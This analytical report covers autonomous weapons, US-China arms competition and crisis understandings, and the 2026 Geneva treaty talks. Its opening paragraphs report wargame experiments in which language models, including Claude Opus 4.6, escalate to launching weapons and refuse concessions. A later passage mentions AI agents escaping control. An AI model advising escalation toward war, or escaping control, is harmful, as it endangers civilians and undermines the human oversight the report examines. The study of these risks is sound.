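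People seem more willing than language models to accept a loss. The allied players in RAND's game withdrew their fleets and let China claim victory, and the human team at George Mason decided not to defend the two island groups. Payne's models never made even a symbolic concession. But this may not be a fixed limit of language models. In the version of Touchent's test where the country was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of English runs but only 43 percent of Japanese ones, accepting near-certain defeat in the other Japanese runs.

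The evidence is thinnest on the effects of speed. RAND's players could only imagine weapons that react faster than people, and language-model experiments proceed in turns, with no penalty for thinking slowly. The refusal to back down in Payne's games resembles the growing exchange in the feedback model of a flash war. But those games show how leaders might choose to escalate, so they provide no evidence about two swarms that start shooting before any leader has made a choice.

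None of these experiments tested what may be the most likely arrangement, in which an officer reads a model's advice and then sends out autonomous weapons. In the debriefing after the George Mason game, the human players said they would often have adopted GPT-4's additional ideas if a member of staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. Those ideas were harmless, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. An officer who came to rely on such suggestions might also accept a more dangerous one, without knowing that the model would have advised something else if asked again.

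## Arms competition and crisis agreements between the United States and China

A government may feel pressure to leave more to machines if it thinks its rivals have done so. Altmann and Sauer expected this pressure to be strongest between leading military powers. The United States and China are both building large fleets of uncrewed systems. Since November 2024, their leaders have also reached several understandings about keeping people in control of AI.

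### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline the forces had received only hundreds, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said that thousands more were on contract and still in production. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, and some members of Congress complained that they could not find out much about the programme.

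Replicator's systems were not necessarily autonomous weapons. The first purchase the Pentagon confirmed was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator watches its video, picks the target and can call off the attack.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Washington Times (2025). The following summer Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put that group and several other drone offices under one manager. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then a small team called Project Agincourt will try out a way of buying weapons in which soldiers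 and engineers work together and units near the front control more of the money.

Spending on autonomy is hard to separate from other military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1 percent of the total. Hegseth also asked Congress for $350 billion in his September speech, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*, but this was for defence as a whole.

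### What China has shown

China publishes no comparable budget, so outsiders know its programmes mainly from parades, air shows and state media. In June 2017 the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small drones together, then a record for fixed-wing aircraft. In 2020 a CETC institute showed a lorry that could launch 48 loitering munitions from tubes. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 the armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground vehicles, surface vessels and very large underwater vehicles. The Jiu Tian, a large uncrewed aircraft designed to release smaller drones in flight, first flew that December.

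These displays are good evidence that China is investing in many kinds of uncrewed system, but they show little about whether people or software would choose the targets. A swarm that holds formation by itself may still attack only when a person orders it to. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Such advertisements are weak evidence of what the drones can do, and even weaker evidence of how the Chinese armed forces would use them.

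### How one side's choice could force the other's

In March 2016, Bob Work said that a competitor might delegate lethal decisions to machines more readily than the United States wanted to. His remark is still the clearest American statement of how an arms race in autonomous weapons could develop. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, quotes a blunter version, in which Work asked how Washington would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". He worried that a military might have to copy a system with worse judgement, because the faster side could win before good judgement made any difference.

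The danger depends on what each government wants. The table shows one side's scores for the four possible outcomes under two assumptions. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Prefers shared restraint | Prefers an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in control | 4 | 3 |
| Only this side delegates | 3 | 4 |
| Both delegate | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival delegates | 0 | 0 |

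A government that prefers an advantage should delegate regardless of what its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival delegates. If both governments reason this way, each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising restraint would not help unless each could check that the other was keeping its promise.

A government that prefers shared restraint will keep people in control as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival delegates, keeping people in control is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) on average, and delegating is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*. Delegating is better once *p* exceeds one third. Two governments that both wanted restraint could therefore end up delegating because each suspected the other and could not see its software.

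Work's remark sounds like the view of a government that prefers shared restraint. If he spoke for Washington, and if Beijing thinks the same way, hotlines, notifications and visible rules could help by lowering each side's estimate of *p*. Altmann and Sauer are closer to the opposite assumption, because they expect the military advantage to be too tempting.

Competition could also reduce safety before anyone decides to delegate decisions to machines. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "race to the bottom", in which each military cuts its testing short for fear that the other will deploy first. They think this pressure is greatest just before and during a war, when a delay could lead to deaths.

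### Action and reaction, or parallel modernisation

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre called talk of an AI arms race overblown. Military spending on AI was fairly modest, and armed forces seemed to be adopting it as they had adopted computers and networks. American plans have grown a great deal since then, which could be a response to China's drones, but both countries could also be building drones because they are effective.

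Replicator was clearly a response to China. Hicks presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people, which makes it part of a general military competition but not a response to Chinese autonomous weapons. Hegseth justified the new command mainly by citing the war in Ukraine, which he took to show the need for a system that can adapt quickly. Chinese officers have watched the same war. If both countries are copying what works there, both programmes could grow even if neither country paid much attention to the other's.

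The Pentagon flew a swarm of 103 drones in October 2016 but did not make the test public until January 2017. The Chinese company CETC had already shown a swarm of 67 in November 2016, so China was not simply copying the American experiment. CETC may still have chosen the number of drones for its June 2017 flight, 119, to beat the American record.

American doctrine offers better evidence of action and reaction. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, lists adversaries' progress as one reason US forces may need fully autonomous systems. President Trump talks about AI in general as a race. After the September summit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

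There is no public case of either country letting a weapon choose targets because the other had done so. The evidence fits two countries modernising in parallel, within a rivalry that makes both spend more. This is only mildly reassuring, because both militaries keep their most advanced programmes secret and a software change could go unnoticed for years. Work's mechanism also requires only that one country believe its rival has delegated targeting decisions to machines, and Esper's speech suggests that a sales brochure can contribute to such a belief.

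### The rules each country has published

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and judging where and when to launch can be enough.

The directive requires two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. In the second review, before the weapon reaches the forces, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its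 attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or very large attacks while an operator supervises. The 2023 version extended this exemption to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so an American uncrewed ship could carry a supervised automatic defence into an encounter at sea without the senior review. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 may have changed some of these rules.

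The new command could make these rules harder to uphold. Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). This is compatible with the directive if the systems are remotely piloted. But an autonomous weapon would normally need both approvals before its first combat test, and a command meant to move quickly will have a reason to request waivers.

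China has published no equivalent specifying which officials must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass. Its public positions are diplomatic. A 2021 position paper said that people should remain in control of weapons that use AI. A 2022 working paper described the autonomous weapons that China considers unacceptable, but it covered only weapons that are lethal, operate with no human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn to do more than people expected of them. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the paper would permit almost everything either country is likely to build.

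Washington has also promoted common standards through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement launched in 2023. It commits governments to have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China has not. The declaration can spread good practices among America's partners, but it provides no reassurance about China, the rival that worried Work.

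### From Lima to Shenzhen

Chinese and American leaders first agreed on a limit to military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in similar terms. The agreement has no inspections, but it may not need them. Horowitz and Scharre had argued that cheating on such a promise would do the other side little harm, because most states would make it only if it already matched their practice. For the same reason, the agreement probably changed little. It does not cover software that warns of an attack or advises a president, or conventional drones that might threaten nuclear forces.

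During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House called "super intelligence", and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News also cites the Chinese foreign ministry for the memorandum and describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

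The AI channel may have little to do with weapons. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides were discussing cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents that escape control, according to the news site Arab 48. The site also reports that the White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. If a drone sank a patrol boat, officials might not know whether to use the AI channel or the military one. The memorandum is more relevant to autonomous weapons, but the announcement was only a promise to conclude it.

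Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military uses.

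| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel for "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel for AI, and a planned memorandum between the militaries |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: a person must be involved in major military actions | AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military uses |

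Xi had said much the same about human control at the White House two months earlier, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Bessent may therefore have given a military meaning to a phrase that China uses about AI in general. Xi may also have said more in private than his government published. Either way, Washington has no published Chinese commitment on weapons to cite if the two sides later disagree. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer a request for details, according to Frudd (2026).

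### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways with different meanings. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that the governments have not said which operations are major, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

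Read broadly, the first version would be stricter than American policy. The Pentagon's directive allows weapons that pick their own targets after launch, and the United States could not use them if a person had to be involved in every decision to attack. A treasury secretary is unlikely to have announced such a change in a television interview without the Pentagon commenting.

The last version would allow almost everything. Generals already decide when to launch major operations, and nobody has proposed leaving that to software. Once a general had given the order, thousands of autonomous drones could choose their own targets without breaking the rule. The rule would also allow the Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, since people launched the drones and picked the petrol station. It would not prevent the encounter that Altmann and Sauer feared, in which two swarms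 on patrol start shooting because of a false alarm, since nobody would have launched an operation.

The word "involved" could describe a person who approves each attack, one who supervises and can stop it, or one who wrote the software's instructions months earlier. In at least some of the Patriot shootdowns, a person approved the attack, which is the strictest of these standards, but the crews still had too little time to correct the machine.

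The understanding could still be a useful starting point, because officials who want to negotiate a more exact agreement can now say that their presidents approved the idea. It may also make a commander in either country hesitate before proposing that software decide when to open fire on the other's forces. But it does not yet give either government a way to tell whether the other is complying.

### A proposal modelled on the Cold War at sea

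Horowitz and Scharre proposed a more practical arrangement, an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. It banned dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, but did not limit the size of either navy. It also created signals for ships to use near each other and regular meetings where naval officers discussed what had gone wrong.

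A version for autonomous systems would have similar parts:

- Rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near the other side's forces.
- Advance information about deployments in disputed areas.
- Meetings between the militaries to answer questions, and possibly a hotline for use during an incident.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with lights, paint or radio signals, and keeping them out of some areas altogether.

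The proposal largely avoids the main problem with a ban, that neither side can inspect the other's software, because its rules would cover outward behaviour. A Chinese captain can see whether an American vessel keeps its distance without knowing what code it runs. The agreement would not have to be legally binding. The best rules would be those that both sides gain from following, as drivers gain from all keeping to the same side of the road.

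A government could even begin alone by announcing that its uncrewed ships will never fire first but will return fire. If its rival adopted the same rule, neither side's ships would start a fight as long as their sensors worked correctly.

### A collision between two uncrewed ships

Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol vessel, both without crews, approach each other near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Without an agreement, neither navy knows whether anyone is steering the other's vessel. If the two collide, one side may suspect deliberate ramming, and an automatic defence system on either vessel could treat the impact as an attack.

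Under the agreement, each navy would already have told the other that autonomous vessels were operating in the area. Both ships would broadcast that they had no crew and were steering themselves. The rules would specify when they must turn away and forbid them to aim weapons. They might still collide because of bad weather, a faulty sensor or software that kept turning both ships in the same direction.

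After the collision, both ships would have orders to stop and hold fire. Duty officers would call each other on the hotline, confirm that nobody had ordered the ramming, and compare the ships' recorded tracks. They would also need to agree on who could recover the wreckage, because each navy would want to study the other's vessel. In December 2016, a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and kept it for several days. At their next regular meeting, the two navies could change the rule that had failed.

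Because nobody would have died in this collision, both governments could more easily accept an explanation, but they would also have less reason to keep their ships apart. The agreement would matter more if an uncrewed ship hit a crewed one.

### Why the agreement might fail

Countries can stop following rules of this kind when compliance becomes dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship had to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do so became an easy target, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule against firing first carries a similar risk for autonomous weapons, because the side that waits may lose its vessels to the first salvo. Governments could probably accept that risk in peacetime and for cheap vessels, but not once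 they expected a war.

The rule against shooting first also depends on software that can recognise an attack. If a ship's sensors mistake a flare for a missile launch, it will fire on a ship that has done nothing, and the rule allows that ship to fire back. The two ships could therefore start the exchange that the agreement was meant to prevent, even though both were following the rule. This is a good reason to combine the rule with a minimum distance between ships or a limit on how many shots software may fire.

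Markings can also mislead. A navy might signal that an autonomous vessel was remotely piloted, or the reverse, and many systems can switch between the two modes. Horowitz and Scharre warn that even the people who operate such systems have sometimes misunderstood what they would do, so a foreign officer could easily misjudge a vessel from a light on its mast. Closed areas would be the hardest part to agree on near disputed islands, because a state that stayed away might seem to be giving up its claim.

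China and the United States already have agreements of this type, with mixed results at best. They signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart, and a hotline does little good if one side refuses calls to show anger.

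The border agreements between India and China are a more hopeful example. They did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably limited the number of deaths. The rule was simple, and every soldier present could see whether the others were following it.

The idea has attracted some interest in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement. Horowitz still supports the idea and suggests building on the two navies' existing talks about maritime incidents. Trump's attitude is an obstacle. Asked in September about working with China on AI, he said he was "not looking to open it up". Advance notice of deployments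 would reveal much less than sharing technology, but the American military may not want to reveal even that.

A hotline call may also come too late to stop weapons that have no radio link. Two governments could agree on a ceasefire but have no way to recall drones that were already searching for targets. Human forces have had the same problem. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

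## The Geneva treaty talks of 2026

Understandings between Washington and Beijing leave out every other government that builds autonomous weapons. The main treaty talks take place in Geneva. The 128 parties to the CCW met there from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding limits. They agreed to spend two more years working on "an instrument" but did not settle whether it would be binding.

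### How one state can stop 127

The CCW is a framework treaty with general rules and five protocols on particular weapons. Altmann and Sauer see the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for autonomous weapons. The protocol forbids one military practice but leaves lasers legal for every other use.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Even if each of the 128 were 99 percent likely to accept a text, and each decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be only about 28 percent. A state that dislikes a proposal can keep objecting, while the proposal's supporters have to keep offering concessions. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, notes that the CCW has not adopted a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions left after a war, but does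 not restrict which weapons armies may use.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, also failed to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the group's task became to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted those elements on 4 September 2026.

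The UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, has gone further. In 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Such resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them.

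### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that the seven countries wanted a treaty within a year.

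Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. Without an agreed agenda, the conference president moved the talks into private sessions. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own autonomous weapons in Ukraine. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because several states that are not parties had been excluded from the negotiations.

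The most detailed account of the bargaining is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. A clear majority at first supported a binding protocol by 2028, but the text then became weaker in stages.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
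| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the US delegation looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States would not commit to a binding treaty either, and it had proposed a five-year timetable, according to RBC-Ukraine. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but did not offer to include human control in a treaty. Because Russia resisted,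 the United States may not have needed to block the text itself.

It is less clear how much other military powers wanted binding rules. The Guardian listed France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France and Germany had joined a paper by states ready to negotiate, submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). Both accounts could be right if the two governments were willing to negotiate a document but did not want all of it to be legally binding.

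### What the mandate commits states to

According to Løvold, the final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews reports that the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and will recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. That would take at least two more agreements by consensus, one among the experts on the text and another among the parties to adopt it as law.

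The mandate uses the same verb as in 2021, but the experts must now write an instrument instead of considering "possible measures". This is some progress after five years, although the mandate does not require the instrument to prohibit anything.

### What the experts' text covers

The September report will probably be the starting point for the new talks. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the experts' chair explained that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not the purpose it was designed for. The report covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, but not one sent against a particular formation that its users have identified.

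By this test, the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia count as autonomous weapons, but a Molniya whose pilot picks the target does not. A Kargu-2 that can work in either mode would count even when its crew picks the target.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from December 2025, shows what states had provisionally agreed by then. It relied heavily on international humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that protects civilians and limits how armies may fight. Its main provisions were:

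- A ban on using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law.
- A ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
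- A duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, with a small exception for training and countermeasures.

The two bans mostly restate existing law. The limits on targets, time and area would add more to it, but the draft said only that states "should" apply them.

The final report was weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. At a preparatory meeting in September, France welcomed the report but said it lacked limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, according to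 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (an automatic transcript).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two further rules in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The second would limit autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it, whereas a tank is very unlikely to switch to civilian use.

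### Which dangers the rules would reduce

The provisions would do much more against unintended escalation than against pre-emption. The ratings below are rough and assume that states comply.

| Provision | Spread | Pre-emption | Unintended escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Little effect | Little effect | Some reduction |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Little effect | Little effect | Large reduction |
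| Deactivation or self-destruction | Little effect | Little effect | Some reduction |
| No transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Some reduction | Little effect | Little effect |
| Red Cross ban on targeting people | Some reduction | Little effect | Some reduction |
| Red Cross limit to military objectives by nature | Little effect | Possible increase | Some reduction |

Limits on a weapon's area of operation and number of attacks are the most direct safeguard against a flash war, because they would help keep swarms apart and make an exchange of fire pause until a person authorised more. A self-destruct timer also works without a radio link, unlike an order to deactivate. But a state would have to tighten these limits in a crisis, when its commanders would most want to loosen them.

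The ban on targeting people could slow the spread of the weapons in Russell's "Slaughterbots" scenario. The Red Cross warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify anti-personnel weapons. Fewer states would make these weapons under a ban, so these groups could find fewer to acquire. The ban might also limit escalation, since deaths provoke stronger reactions than lost machines. It would do little to stop groups from building their own weapons, because the CCW binds governments.

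The limit to military objectives by nature protects civilians, but it does so by directing autonomous weapons towards missiles, radars and warships, whose loss could make a nuclear power fear a disarming strike. A version of Spiderweb without pilots would comply with the limit because bombers are military objectives by nature, but the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not.

Altmann and Sauer suggest that the leading military powers could reduce this danger by agreeing never to use autonomous weapons against certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. A treaty could combine this ban with the Red Cross rule, allowing autonomous attacks on tanks but not on missile submarines. But Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would agree to such a ban, just as they doubt that states would agree to keep swarms apart.

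Delegates at the Geneva talks said little about stability because the CCW exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. An attack on a military radar can comply fully with humanitarian law and still start a war. Most of the discussion concerned humanitarian law and procedure, but at the September meeting the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, partly as a confidence-building measure.

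Escalation received more attention in separate UN talks on military AI in 2026. Many participants warned that faster decisions would increase the risk of unintended escalation, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. But those talks were only an exchange of views, and the United States and Russia had voted against the resolution that set them up (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit on responsible military AI signed even its declaration of non-binding principles, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

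### Checking what software did

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but counting drones would not reveal which of them choose their own targets. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let others inspect the software in its weapons. Turkey's statement in September supports their view, since Turkey insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. An inspection would prove little anyway, because the owner could change the software back within minutes.

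Defining autonomous weapons by capability would make inspection only slightly easier. Inspectors would no longer have to know which mode a crew had chosen, but they would still have to establish what the software could do. A state could also install autonomous software after the inspection.

Altmann and Sauer therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require human control over selecting and attacking targets, and each weapon system would carry a recorder called a "glass box", so named because its design would be open to everyone. It would work as follows:

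1. The system saves the sensor data and commands from the moments before the attack, including the commands that selected and engaged the target.
2. The glass box calculates a short code, called a hash, from this record and stores the code with the time. The hash does not reveal the record, but changing even one character in the record would produce a different hash.
3. The state keeps the full record secret.
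4. If another state suspects a violation, an international body can ask for the record in encrypted form. Investigators calculate the hash again and compare it with the stored one.

With a typical 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record would match the original hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Investigators who had the original hash could therefore detect any change a government made to the record.

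The proposal could also help in a crisis. A state that called an incident an accident could support that claim with a record and a matching hash, if it was willing to release them within hours.

However, a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the attack, not that the record was accurate. A state could program its software to fake an operator's approvals. Even a genuine approval might be a formality, though the timing could help to show this. If one operator approved 40 targets in a minute, he had an average of 1.5 seconds for each.

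Records can also go missing. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, so the glass box would need to transmit the hash beforehand, and jamming could prevent that. The treaty might treat a missing record as a violation, but then an enemy could make an innocent state look guilty by jamming its drones. If investigators accepted jamming as an excuse, guilty states would claim it too. Recorders also fail for ordinary reasons, as they did in the Patriot battalion that shot down Nathan White in 2003.

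Investigators would also need to know whose weapon it was before they could ask for a record, and small drones are often hard to trace. For pre-emption, the biggest weakness is that records become available only after an attack, so they cannot help a government in a crisis judge whether its rival's swarms will wait for an order.

A treaty can still influence behaviour without good verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, but soldiers, engineers or journalists may expose violations. This is less reassuring, though, to a government that fears losing a war to a rival that cheats.

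### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It argued that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India wanted more time for discussion. It pointed out that the technology is changing quickly and that states face different security threats. It also did not want rules that stigmatised new technology.

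The experts' drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also drew legal objections. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia called the phrase subjective, and the United States said that humanitarian law contains no such requirement. The objection to vague language is reasonable, since states could sign the same words and apply them quite differently, but it could also be a reason to negotiate a more exact standard.

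The states that want a treaty reply that general principles leave too much to each government. Austria warned that having many national interpretations could undermine the law. States are supposed to review new weapons for legality, but Altmann and Sauer point out that few do and none has to share the results. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of killing the wounded or those trying to surrender.

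Supporters also argue that rules are easier to agree on before most armies depend on the weapons. Brazil's delegate said the world was already late because the weapons were in use. Ukraine supported or was open to a new protocol, although it has tested such weapons. A state under attack may want limits that apply to everyone but be unwilling to give up an advantage alone.

If existing law were enough, a treaty that repeated it would burden Russia and the United States very little. Their resistance probably has more to do with the limits that might follow. Such limits are a real military concern, particularly when the two states cannot verify whether their rivals comply. But existing law is insufficient to address the risk of unwanted war, because it does not set out how states should keep lawful attacks from escalating.

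In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, objects to treating a full treaty as the only success. He and a colleague found that officials are considering many options, including political commitments and rules that cover security as well as humanitarian harm. A modest first step might lead to stronger rules later, but some governments fear that a weak agreement would remove the pressure for a strong one.

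### Treaties without the major powers

The CCW has a little-used procedure that would let a majority start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8, any state can propose a new protocol in writing. If at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. By September, 70 parties had expressed support for negotiations, and Panama had suggested exploring this route. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which was adopted by consensus, so a single state could still block the result.

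States could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. After talks in Geneva stalled, supporters of a ban on cluster munitions began a separate process in Oslo in February 2007 and agreed on a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch may have been referring to this when she said in November that treaties can take 15 months. States could also use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

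The drawback is that the states that object most can stay out. The United States, Russia, Ukraine, China, India and Israel never joined the cluster-munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons in the present war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, as Lithuania did in 2025. The treaty still had some influence outside its membership. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016.

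South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in Geneva and cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen divisions. South Korea stressed that all the major states needed to stay involved, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. Løvold concludes from the November result that states serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

A treaty made outside the Geneva talks would be most useful against the spread of autonomous weapons. If a hundred governments refused to make, buy or transfer anti-personnel versions, the market would shrink and manufacturers might become more cautious, although Russia or Iran could still supply armed groups. The treaty would do much less to prevent pre-emption or a flash war, which depend on how particular rivals deploy their forces against each other. If China and the United States stayed out, it would not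 change the rules governing an encounter between their swarms in the South China Sea.
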